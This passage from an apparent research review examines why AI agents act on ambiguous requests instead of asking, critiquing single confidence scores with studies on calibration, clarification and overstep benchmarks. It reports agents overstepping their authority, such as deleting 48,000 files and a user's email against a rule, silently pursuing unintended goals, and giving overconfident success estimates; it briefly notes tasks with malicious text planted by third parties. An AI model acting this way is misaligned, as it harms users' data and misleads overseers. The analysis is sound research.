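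Most of the other triggers don't involve ambiguity, such as an urgent item just outside the task or a shortcut that saves steps. Malicious text planted by a third party accounts for 118 of the 286 tasks, or 41%. This roughly limits how large a role ambiguity could play, but the paper gives no rate for each trigger, so the actual share can't be determined from its published results. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious ones (17.6%).

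The word "overstep" can also be misleading for the ambiguous tasks. The benchmark treats one reading as the user's intention, so an agent that adopts another plausible reading has guessed wrong about the request, but the benchmark counts this as exceeding its authority. Even the researchers' boundary can be unclear. In one task, a user asks the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sends the venue, city and ticket tier. A human judge considered this an overstep, but the AI model that scored the runs did not. The human and the model agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both judged.

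### Failures that a request-uncertainty signal could prevent

A request-uncertainty signal can help only if the agent still sees more than one plausible reading just before it takes the harmful action. It could help with the alarm request that gives no time, the film request that matches several versions, and tasks whose scope is unclear. In these cases, a warning would lead the agent to ask the user a question, and the answer would change what the agent does.

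It would not have saved the 48,000 files. A better estimate of action confidence might have, if it had prompted the agent to check where the folders led before deleting anything. For Yue's inbox, a signal would have helped only if the shortened record had left some doubt about whether the agent was allowed to delete email. If the record had lost all trace of the rule, nothing in it would have raised that doubt. Software that blocks deletions until the user approves them would have worked in either case, because it doesn't depend on the rule staying in the record.

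In Baude's case, a signal might have led Claude to ask which page numbers he meant. His answer would probably not have mentioned deletion, and if a faulty command removed the files, asking might not have prevented the loss.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject area. But the user was a simulation that answered whenever the agent contacted it and always refused unauthorised actions, and the tasks in which agents chose to ask may have differed in other ways. The researchers caution against concluding that the questions caused the lower rate.

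Agents asked the user questions in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of those runs they asked only after the first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it.

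## Why a single confidence score leads agents to act on ambiguous requests

Agents that could ask a question often act instead, or ask only after the damage is done. One possible cause is the score that decides between acting and asking. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An ambiguous request and a difficult task can call for different responses.
2. A single confidence score can be equal in the two situations.
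3. A rule that sees only the score gives the same response to equal scores.
4. The rule therefore responds wrongly in at least one of the two situations.

For the difficult task, suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel my gym membership". The user belongs to one gym, so the request has only one reading, but the gym's cancellation page works only 49% of the time and otherwise times out harmlessly. The agent's action confidence is therefore 0.49. With only one reading, the overall success probability is also 0.49, the same as for "cancel my subscription" when the user has two subscriptions.

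The two cases need different remedies. Asking "News or music?" raises the chance of cancelling the right subscription from 0.49 to 0.98, but asking about the gym would not make its website work. Retrying helps mainly with the gym. If the timeouts are independent, a second attempt raises the chance of success there to 1 − 0.51² = 0.74, while a second attempt at the music service raises the chance of cancelling the right subscription only to 0.50.

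The first premise doesn't hold for every pair of cases. An agent may have to ask the user about a mistyped password even though the request is clear, and it may reasonably guess at the meaning of an ambiguous request when a mistake would do no harm. The argument only requires that some pairs call for different responses.

The third premise is true by definition of any software that compares a score with a threshold, and such software is common. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reviews methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer, most of which compare a confidence estimate with a threshold. The existing methods do not distinguish a flaw in the question from a limit of the model. The premise fits less well when the language model itself chooses whether to act or ask, because it can also read the request.

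Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) generalize the argument in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They call a summary of an agent's situation sufficient if some rule can always pick a best available action from the summary alone. A score that is the same in two situations with different best actions is not sufficient, whatever threshold is used.

The harm from this failure depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that 30% of the cases with a score of 0.49 are ambiguous requests and the rest are clear but difficult tasks. A rule that always acts at this score is wrong in 30% of these cases, and one that always asks is wrong in 70%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least the share of the rarer case multiplied by the margin by which the right response beats the alternatives. A single score therefore does little harm where ambiguous requests are rare or mistakes have minor consequences.

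### Two ways of merging the quantities

Whether the second premise holds depends on what the score measures. It could be action confidence, which assumes the adopted reading is correct, or the overall success probability, which averages over all the readings. The table shows what happens if the agent acts when its score reaches a threshold and otherwise asks the user what they meant.

| Score | Threshold | "Cancel my subscription" | "Cancel my gym membership" |
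|---|---|---|---|
| Action confidence (0.98 and 0.49) | 0.4 | Acts on an arbitrary reading | Acts, as it should |
| Action confidence (0.98 and 0.49) | 0.6 | Acts on an arbitrary reading | Asks a pointless question |
| Overall success probability (0.49 and 0.49) | 0.4 | Acts on an arbitrary reading | Acts, as it should |
| Overall success probability (0.49 and 0.49) | 0.6 | Asks, as it should | Asks a pointless question |

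No row has the right response to both requests. Action confidence gives the two requests different scores, but in the wrong order. Raising the threshold makes the agent ask about the gym long before it asks about the subscription, and a threshold above 0.98 would make it ask about nearly everything. Reversing the rule, so that the agent asks when its score is high, would work for these two requests but would also make it ask about every clear, easy request.

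When the score measures confidence in the action, the ambiguous request "cancel my subscription" gets the same score, 0.98, as a request from a user who has only one subscription, on a website that works 98% of the time. The second premise therefore still holds, but the ambiguous request shares its score with a clear and easy task instead of a difficult one.

A single score directly explains why agents act on ambiguous requests only if it measures confidence in the action, because ambiguity doesn't affect that score. If the score is the overall probability of success, ambiguity lowers it, and the agent's behaviour depends on the threshold. A high threshold would make the agent ask too many questions about difficult tasks, which is a different fault. Matsnev describes both outcomes. An agent with one score may report the same low confidence it would for a difficult task, or it may adopt an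 arbitrary interpretation with high confidence and fail without anyone noticing.

Agents do fail in this way without it being noticed. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested them on machine-learning competitions without telling them how entries would be scored. Performance fell by 15% to 35%, and in many failures the agent built a serious model for a plausible but unintended goal without mentioning that the scoring measure was missing. In one competition, the agent gave yes-or-no answers when it should have ranked cases by probability. When agents could ask about the missing details, the share of entries with an unintended goal fell to 4% or less.

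This result is stronger evidence that agents act on ambiguous requests than that a single confidence score causes them to. The agents improved when they could ask, so at least part of the problem is that they previously couldn't. An agent with no one to ask has to choose an interpretation, whatever its score measures.

### Why scores tend to leave the request out

An agent asked for its confidence could honestly report either its confidence in the action or its uncertainty about the request. Three features of how agents work could push it towards reporting confidence in the action: it gives the score after choosing an action, its later steps build on the interpretation it chose, and training often rewards finishing the task.

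Matsnev's one-score agents are designed to write their reasoning, then name an action, then give a confidence score. By that point the agent has settled on the music service, so the natural thing to rate is the cancellation. Matsnev suggests that the scores are overconfident because an agent committed to an action has an incentive to justify it, but did not test this by changing the order of the output.

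*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of seeing an earlier choice. Models chose between two latitudes for a city and then answered again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". In the condition with no new information, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence in it was 0.21 too high on average, and the model never changed its answer.

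In an easier test, the researchers showed the model a wrong answer as if it were its own, and the model changed it about three-quarters of the time, so it was not just copying. The experiment shows that a model's own earlier choice can raise its confidence without any new evidence. But it used factual questions, and the researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities, so an agent's stated confidence might not rise by the same amount after it chooses between two subscriptions.

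The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the advice justified. An agent might therefore abandon its reading of a request quickly if something contradicted it, but often nothing contradicts a wrong reading. The music service, for instance, confirms the cancellation, and the agent takes this as a success.

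Research on coding agents is more mixed on how confidence changes during a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance of success before, during and after an attempt at each of 100 programming tasks. A fresh copy of the same model made the before and after estimates. When GPT-5.2-Codex was shown the finished code, its average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, with 22% succeeding, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 61%, with 27% succeeding.

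Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished solution draws attention to how plausible it looks. In one task, after exploring the existing code but before seeing a solution, the model put the chance of success at 45%, mainly because the exact name of a browser setting was hard to know. Its estimate rose to 82% once it saw a plausible-looking solution, but that solution failed. An agent that fills a gap in a request with a plausible reading could become more confident in the same way, although the missing detail in this example was about the software, not the user's wishes.

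Other results from the same study suggest that commitment doesn't always inflate confidence. Gemini's average estimate was higher before it saw a proposed solution (99%) than afterwards. Confidence also usually fell in the middle of a run. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones.

Studies of other kinds of agent also give mixed results on how reliable confidence scores are. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that act in an environment. Late in a run, average confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models, and calibration was worse than early in the run for seven of them. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence at the last step was 15 points above its earlier average on correct runs and 6 points below it on incorrect ones. These findings are compatible,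 because a score can be higher on correct runs than on incorrect ones and still be too high overall.

None of these experiments compared clear requests with ambiguous ones. They measure confidence that the task will succeed, so the claim that later steps hide doubts about the request is still a conjecture. It is somewhat plausible because timeouts and failed tests can lower an agent's confidence when its method is wrong, but an agent that misreads the request and then works without errors gets no such warning.

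The claim about training is also partly conjecture. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that if a benchmark scores only completed tasks, an agent that is missing a detail may do better by guessing than by using turns to ask. It also reports that current graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. If a correct guess scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an agent that guesses between two subscriptions scores about 0.5 on average, while one that stops scores 0.

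That argument is about incentives in benchmarks and doesn't show how training affects a confidence score. It would apply to training only if developers rewarded models in the same way, and not all do. Anthropic, for example, reports that it rewards Claude for pausing in ambiguous situations. Rewarding an agent for finishing could also make it guess without changing its confidence, in which case the score would not be the cause of the guessing.

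### A calibrated probability of success

A critic could reply that the score only needs to be the correct probability that the user will get what they wanted. If an agent knew that this probability was 49%, it could judge whether to act without knowing the source of the other 51%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a setting in which a single confidence score is enough to decide whether to answer. A model must answer a factual question or say that it doesn't know. With a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85, and declining earns zero. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 0.85, so the model should answer exactly when p is above 0.85. This rule holds whether a low p comes from an ambiguous question or a missing fact.

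The same rule works for an agent that can only act or stop, if stopping has the same value in every case. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent would leave both the subscription and the gym membership alone, which is right if mistakes are harmful enough to justify that threshold. The rule fails once the agent can also ask, because asking helps a great deal in one case and not at all in the other. The probability of success doesn't capture this difference because it only describes what happens if the agent acts.

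Better calibration cannot supply the missing information, because both scores of 0.49 are already perfectly calibrated. Standard recalibration methods also keep scores in the same order, so any threshold on the new scores selects the same cases as some threshold on the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with small open models as the agents. They replayed each run up to a chosen point and then tried three options: continue, hand over to a more capable system, or quit. Among points with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and these two groups were mixed together across the range of risk scores. Recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

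The researchers then trained the score to predict how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the agent would fail, keeping the same inputs and method. The average shortfall from the best option dropped from 0.513 to 0.094, on a scale where a success is worth 1 and a failure −1, before costs. In a further test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of handovers to GPT-5.4 handed over 35% of tasks, compared with 48% for one that relied on predicted failure, and more tasks succeeded (45% against 37%).

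These experiments tested handovers to a stronger model rather than questions to a user, and the improvement was small on two benchmarks of mathematics and question answering. They still give good evidence that, in at least one setting, cases with equal risk often need different remedies. They also show that one number can work well if it measures the right thing. For an agent that chooses only between acting and asking, a single score for how much the user's answer would improve the outcome could be enough.

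Acting on a good prediction of failure can even lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones. When it predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, these interruptions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38%, because they disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

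Their formula shows why the risk of failure is not enough. If p is the failure rate without interruptions, r the share of failing runs that an interruption rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it derails, then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In one pilot test, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interrupting helped only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. Asking what the user meant can prevent nearly all the failures caused by choosing the wrong subscription, but none of those caused by the gym's website. The same value of p therefore justifies a question in the first case but not in the second.

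### The ideal decision-maker

A more theoretical objection is that a perfectly rational agent doesn't need a request-uncertainty score. It would assign a probability to each reading of the request and estimate how well each possible action would turn out under each reading. It would treat asking a question as one of those actions, with its own downsides, and choose the action with the highest expected value. It would not need to calculate an entropy or compare a score with a threshold.

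Suri and colleagues built an agent partly along these lines. It treats the user's intended tool call as unknown and keeps a probability for each candidate call. When the user answers a question, the agent removes the values that the answer rules out and updates the probabilities. It asks a question when the expected benefit of an answer is large enough to justify asking.

The objection is correct about an agent that keeps P(i) and S(a, i) separate, because anyone could calculate its uncertainty about the request from those values. The argument against a single score applies to an agent that discards them and passes on only one number.

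Most agents built on language models are far from the ideal. Lin and colleagues explain that classical decision theory usually assumes an explicit model of how the environment behaves, which an agent can use to update its beliefs. A language model has no such explicit model and no list of probabilities that the surrounding software can read. A separate score for request uncertainty is a rough substitute for part of that list, and an agent with a good list would not need it.

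### A written explanation beside the score

Agents also produce text, which may include information missing from the score. An agent could report 0.49 and add "I don't know which subscription the user means" or "the website keeps timing out". A person or another program that read the explanation could choose the right response, so the third premise would no longer apply.

This objection applies especially to Matsnev's experiment. The one-score agents had to explain what information might be missing or unclear, and on the shopping and household tasks they had instructions to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. They could ask whenever they chose, without a threshold, so the lack of a second score cannot fully explain any failure to ask.

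However, the explanation had limited influence in that set-up. The agents wrote it after choosing the action, so it could not change that choice. One version of the one-score agent kept the score and explanation in its record, but another dropped both, so they were not available to later steps.

When household requests left out an object or location, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked for clarification 90% of the time with the simplest one-score prompt, while GLM-4.7 did so less than 5% of the time. DeepSeek also did slightly better overall with one score than with two on a measure that penalized needless questions. The argument for a separate score is therefore strongest for software that acts on the number alone. A second score may or may not help a model that reads the request and reasons about it before acting, so this needs to be tested.

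### Decisions that need more than two numbers

Lin and colleagues report an argument by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci that even two scores, one for confidence in the action and one for uncertainty about the request, may not be enough for an agent. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. An agent could have the same action confidence and request uncertainty in both cases, but it has far more reason to ask a question before sending the email.

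Two scores also don't show which question to ask or whether the user could answer it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in their setting, where an agent cannot use the difference in value between handing over and continuing to decide when to quit, because both options may be bad. A controller that estimated both values separately did better than one that used only the difference. How much information an agent needs depends on its choices, and there is no reason to expect two numbers to be enough for all of them.

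An agent that measures action confidence and request uncertainty separately can treat the subscription and the gym differently. It can ask the user about the subscription, where the request uncertainty is 1 bit, and try the gym's website again, where the request uncertainty is zero.

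## How confidence scores behave on ambiguous inputs

Most measurements of confidence scores on ambiguous inputs come from question answering, because questions are easy to write and their answers are easy to check. These results also matter for agents, because an agent deciding what "cancel my subscription" means is in much the same position as a model deciding what an unclear question means.

### One question in three versions

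*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares scores on closely matched questions. The researchers took questions that have several correct answers, had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways, and had graduate students check, correct or reject every version. This left 539 sets of three:

- A clear question has one right answer, so the only uncertainty is whether the model knows it.
- A free-choice question accepts any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
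- An ambiguous question lacks a detail it needs, such as "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?" The clear version names the region.

Five models answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. For an ambiguous question, a response counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B did this 19 times in 539, Qwen did it four times, and the other three models never did. This is partly because the prompt told the models to "Provide only the answer" in one short sentence, so these rates don't show how often the models would ask in an ordinary conversation.

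The researchers then tested 16 ways of scoring the models' uncertainty. Some use token probabilities, some measure agreement among sampled answers, and some combine the two. Semantic entropy, for example, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely probability is spread over the groups. Semantic density measures how close in meaning the samples are to the model's main answer, giving more weight to the likelier samples. To get the model's stated confidence, they showed it its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

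### The prediction rejection ratio

To evaluate a score, the researchers ranked a model's answers by it and discarded the most uncertain ones first. If the score is good, the share of correct answers among the rest rises quickly. The prediction rejection ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect discarding:

ratio = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

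A perfect score gets 1, a useless one gets about 0, and one that is worse than random gets a negative number.

Suppose a model gives four answers, two of them right, and the score ranks them from most to least uncertain as wrong, right, wrong, right. If we discard the most uncertain answers first, the share of correct answers among the rest is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1 after discarding none, one, two and three, which averages 0.667. Perfect discarding would give 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, averaging 0.792, and random discarding would average 0.5. The score improves on random discarding by 0.167 and perfect discarding improves on it by 0.292, so the ratio is about 0.57. The scores in the study performed at about this level on clear questions.

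The table gives the ratio for five of the methods, averaged over the five models. The last column combines clear and ambiguous questions because almost every response to an ambiguous question counted as wrong, so ambiguous questions alone would provide few right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

| Scoring method | Clear | Free choice | Clear and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
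| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |

On average, all 16 methods did worse on free-choice questions and on the mixture than on clear questions. With all three kinds of question together, the best method reached only 0.426.

### Free choice and ambiguity have opposite effects

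When a question has several valid answers, a model can look less certain than it should. A model equally likely to name any of eight desert animals gets the same score as one guessing among eight answers to a question with one correct answer, so knowing more valid answers can make the score worse. The ratio for the probability of the whole answer fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 0.594 to 0.585 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that small models may know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it.

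Confidence scores tend to stay high on ambiguous requests, because a model often settles on one reading and answers it consistently. In the subscription story, the agent may find the music service's receipt first on every run. If ten runs all cancel the music service, a score based on agreement will be 1.0, even though half of the users in this situation wanted to cancel the news site. The score reflects the ambiguity only if the runs adopt different readings.

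A model may also lack the information to recognize a second reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer depends on whether the user means the 1967 or the 2016 film, but a model with information about only one of the films has only one candidate answer.

*Why Don't You Know?* describes ambiguity as deflating uncertainty estimates, meaning that ambiguous questions receive lower uncertainty than questions the model gets wrong. Ambiguous questions still tend to receive higher uncertainty than questions the model gets right, so the scores contain some information about ambiguity.

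When all the questions were clear, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was lower for the wrong answer in 92% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With the ambiguous questions added, this fell to 66%. GPT-4.1 had answered only 28 clear questions wrongly, so nearly all the "wrong" responses in the mixture were answers to ambiguous questions. For those alone, the rate works out at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

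The probability of the whole answer did not show the same decline on GPT-4.1. It ranked a wrong response as more uncertain in 72% of pairs without the ambiguous questions and in 73% with them. The comparison is rough because there were so few ordinary errors, but it suggests that ambiguity does not make every score worse at ranking responses on every model.

### Stated confidence and newer models

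The performance of stated confidence varied more between models than the averages suggest. GPT-4.1 had by far the best ratio on clear questions, 0.855, but its ratio fell to 0.305 when the researchers added ambiguous ones. The ratio fell only from 0.572 to 0.528 for Qwen 2.5 14B, and from 0.764 to 0.530 for Llama 3.3 70B. For those two models, stated confidence did better than all 15 other methods on the mix of clear and ambiguous questions.

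The researchers ran a smaller test on two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason at length before they answer. These models don't expose token probabilities, so the test covered only stated confidence and four measures of agreement among samples. Adding ambiguous questions lowered the ratio for every method on both models, but stated confidence held up best:

| Scoring method | GPT-5.4, clear | GPT-5.4, with ambiguous | GPT-5.6, clear | GPT-5.6, with ambiguous |
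|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.625 | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.387 |
| Eccentricity (how far apart the samples are in meaning) | 0.745 | 0.435 | 0.583 | 0.250 |

The problem is therefore not confined to old models. But the results weaken the claim that a single score must hide ambiguity, since stated confidence was the best method tested under ambiguity on four of the seven models. The prompt's wording may help, because it asks for the probability that the answer is correct. This encourages the model to consider whether the question has a definite answer, which an estimate of overall success probability should take into account. Asking an agent only how confident it is in an action doesn't encourage it to consider whether the request is ambiguous.

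The ambiguous questions may also have been unusually easy to recognise. A question about "that region" is obviously incomplete when no region has been named, but "cancel my subscription" looks complete until the agent finds receipts for two subscriptions.

### Why a spread of answers does not reveal its cause

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical reason why many scores fail when a question has several valid answers. They compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the true probabilities:

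total uncertainty = entropy of the true probabilities + distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the model's own error, which a confidence score is supposed to detect. If only one answer is right, the true entropy is zero and the divergence depends only on how much probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't give much to the right answer, so its error must be large. A narrow spread makes a small error likely as long as the model is usually right when it is confident.

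The guarantee no longer holds when there are several valid answers. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of one half. Its error is zero if both are valid and equally common, but 1 bit if only one is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score calculated from them is the same too. Tomov and colleagues prove that this is true of any probabilities the model might give.

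They deliberately leave out questions that the user could clarify. Most of their questions allow a free choice, such as naming one component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. But the proof doesn't depend on why there are several answers. If an agent cancels the music service in half of its runs and the news site in the other half, the split doesn't show whether it correctly judged the request to be ambiguous or overlooked a message in which the user named the news site.

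The proof therefore supports the argument against a single score, at least for scores calculated from the spread of a model's answers. Methods that generate clarifications are meant to avoid this limit by checking how the answers change once the request is clearer. The proof doesn't rule out a useful stated confidence score, because a model can take the request itself into account when stating one.

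To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues compared pairs of questions and measured how often a score gave the higher uncertainty to the one on which the model's error was larger. Guessing would be right half the time. Across six models, semantic entropy was right in 73% to 91% of pairs on questions with one answer, but only in 52% to 59% on a set of questions with several answers. On another set, adapted from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, it was right in 57% to 67%. The paper's term "near-random" fits the 52% to 59% results better than the AmbigQA results.

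An earlier study, *MAQA* (2024), also found that the performance of confidence scores fell less on AmbigQA than on questions with several valid answers. *MAQA* attributes this to the fact that most AmbigQA questions still call for a single answer. The result fits the averages in *Why Don't You Know?*, where free choice reduced most methods' performance more than ambiguity did.

### Different ideas of a wrong answer

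Part of the poor performance that Tomov and colleagues report depends on how they define error. They estimated the true probabilities by counting how often facts appear in Wikipedia. For a question asking for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, this gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that is certain of "Elsa" is always correct, but they assign it a large error because its probabilities don't match these estimates. A low uncertainty score for that model would be reasonable if the aim is to predict wrong answers.

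In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) count an answer as correct if it matches any of the accepted ones. They trained small networks to use six uncertainty scores to predict whether a model's answer was wrong, and found that the scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. They then added an estimate of how likely each question was to be ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised the rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513. With all six scores together, the ratio rose only from 0.555 to 0.571.

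Not all of this improvement comes from knowing about ambiguity. When the researchers used the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of the estimates, semantic entropy reached only 0.471. On a trivia dataset, one weak score rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimates but fell slightly, to 0.196, with the labels. The researchers suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the network estimating ambiguity may have passed on information from other uncertainty scores. The gains from the labels are a safer guide to how much knowing about ambiguity helps, and on AmbigQA they were modest.

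One of their examples shows why the definition of error matters for agents. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 in total or 21 before the game stops getting harder. Because the model's answers varied, the predicted error was 73.8% when based on semantic entropy alone, but it fell to almost zero when the predictor also received the ambiguity estimate. The lower prediction is correct if either answer is acceptable, but *Why Don't You Know?* would count both answers as wrong because the model did not ask which number the user wanted.

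If a user with two subscriptions asks an agent to cancel one without saying which, a predictor trained to accept any plausible reading would give either cancellation a low risk of error, making the agent more likely to go ahead.

### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, a method that Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, uses confidence scores to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several possible next actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps the actions whose probability passes a cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person for help.

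The cutoff comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The developer runs the model on example tasks whose right action is known, and sets the cutoff so that the set contains the right action in a chosen share of them, such as 80%. On similar tasks, the set will then contain the right action about 80% of the time. But this is an average, so if half of the tasks are ambiguous, the set could contain the right action in 95% of clear tasks and only 65% of ambiguous ones.

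The rule also doesn't account for why several actions are left. Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and an agent has to cancel a subscription. If it gives the music service and the news site 0.5 each, both pass, and the agent rightly asks which one the user means. But if it is cancelling the user's only gym membership and gives 0.5 to trying the website again and 0.4 to phoning the gym, both pass again, and it asks for help although the request is clear. In the first case, if the agent had settled on the music service and given it 0.95, it would have acted without asking.

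*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests KnowNo and similar methods on 1,000 pairs of instructions for a kitchen robot, each with an ambiguous and a clear version of the same task. For example, the ambiguous version tells the robot to pour coffee into "a mug" when there is a ceramic one and a glass one, and the clear version says "a ceramic mug". In 42% of the pairs, the missing detail is a matter of preference, so the robot should ask. In the rest, the robot should not need to ask because common sense or basic safety determines the answer, as when it needs a microwave-safe plate.

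The table shows the share of tasks on which the robot asked for help. LofreeCP also uses conformal prediction, but it relies on the frequency and similarity of sampled answers instead of token probabilities.

| Method and model | Clear instructions | Missing preference |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% |
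| LofreeCP, Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% |

Compared with clear instructions, missing preferences raised the rate of clarifying questions by at most two percentage points for any combination of method and model. The researchers suggest that KnowNo rarely triggered questions with GPT models because these models gave one option a much higher probability than the others, so only that option passed the cutoff. Models in the question-answering study similarly settled on one reading and appeared sure of it.

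The evidence has weaknesses. The models are all several generations old. The paper also measures how often the set of actions was larger for the ambiguous version of a task, but its figures are inconsistent. According to the text, only LofreeCP reached even 10%, but in the table KnowNo reaches up to 40%.

KnowNo did better on its own, simpler test tasks. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated those tests with GPT-3.5, the method succeeded on 79% of tasks and asked for help on 85%. But only 170 of the 300 tasks are ambiguous, so at this rate the robot must have asked for help on more than half of the clear ones. The 79% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the method can detect ambiguity.

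### Agents over many steps

The tendency to settle on one interpretation probably carries over from question answering to software agents, because an agent must also adopt an interpretation before it acts. The size of the effect may differ, because an agent can look up details that a question-answering model has to guess, and what it finds can raise or lower its confidence for reasons unrelated to what the user meant.

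Studies of agents suggest that their confidence is unreliable even without deliberate ambiguity. In the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues, models overestimated their chances on average and struggled to tell good attempts from bad ones. When they reviewed finished code, they gave a successful attempt a higher estimate than a failed one in only 51% to 58% of pairs, depending on the model. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

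When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs, the share of failed attempts that it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so it made the model more cautious but no better at spotting failures. A reviewer looking for bugs may also miss a misunderstood request, so it would need to look for other readings of the request too.

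Lin and colleagues measured four models' confidence at several points during runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Combining results from all points also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

Even if an agent's confidence in each step is accurate, its confidence in the whole run may not be. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right. If errors are independent, about 35% of runs will have no errors. If errors always occur together in the same runs, 90% of runs will have none. Misreading the request makes the problem worse, because an agent can complete every step successfully and still cancel the wrong subscription.

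*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested whether an agent could judge how much a result depended on choices that the task left open. A supervising agent reviewed finished data analyses and estimated how many of 100 repeats, each with slightly different but reasonable decisions, would reach a more positive conclusion. The researchers compared these estimates with the results of other runs. The rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when it did not. Most of the agent's estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the actual figure. The agent could not reliably estimate from reviewing an analysis how other reasonable choices would change its conclusion.

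## Measuring ambiguity by generating clarifications

Variation in a model's answers doesn't by itself show why they vary. To test whether the request is ambiguous, the model adds a detail that settles the meaning and answers again. If the variation disappears, the request was ambiguous.

This distinction seems to match the one statisticians have long made between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that more training would not remove, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge that more training could fill, such as the year of a battle. Researchers usually class ambiguity as aleatoric, because more training would not reveal what the user left unsaid.

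### Ambiguity changes category once an agent can ask

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this classification breaks down in conversation, because an agent can change its own input by asking questions. If a user says "cancel my subscription", the uncertainty about which service they mean is irreducible given only those words, but the agent could remove it by asking one question.

The argument comes from an engineering paper, *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009). It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. On this view, the label depends on what someone intends to do about the uncertainty. The doubt about the subscription is epistemic while the agent may still ask, becomes aleatory when it decides not to, and becomes epistemic again if it thinks of another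 question.

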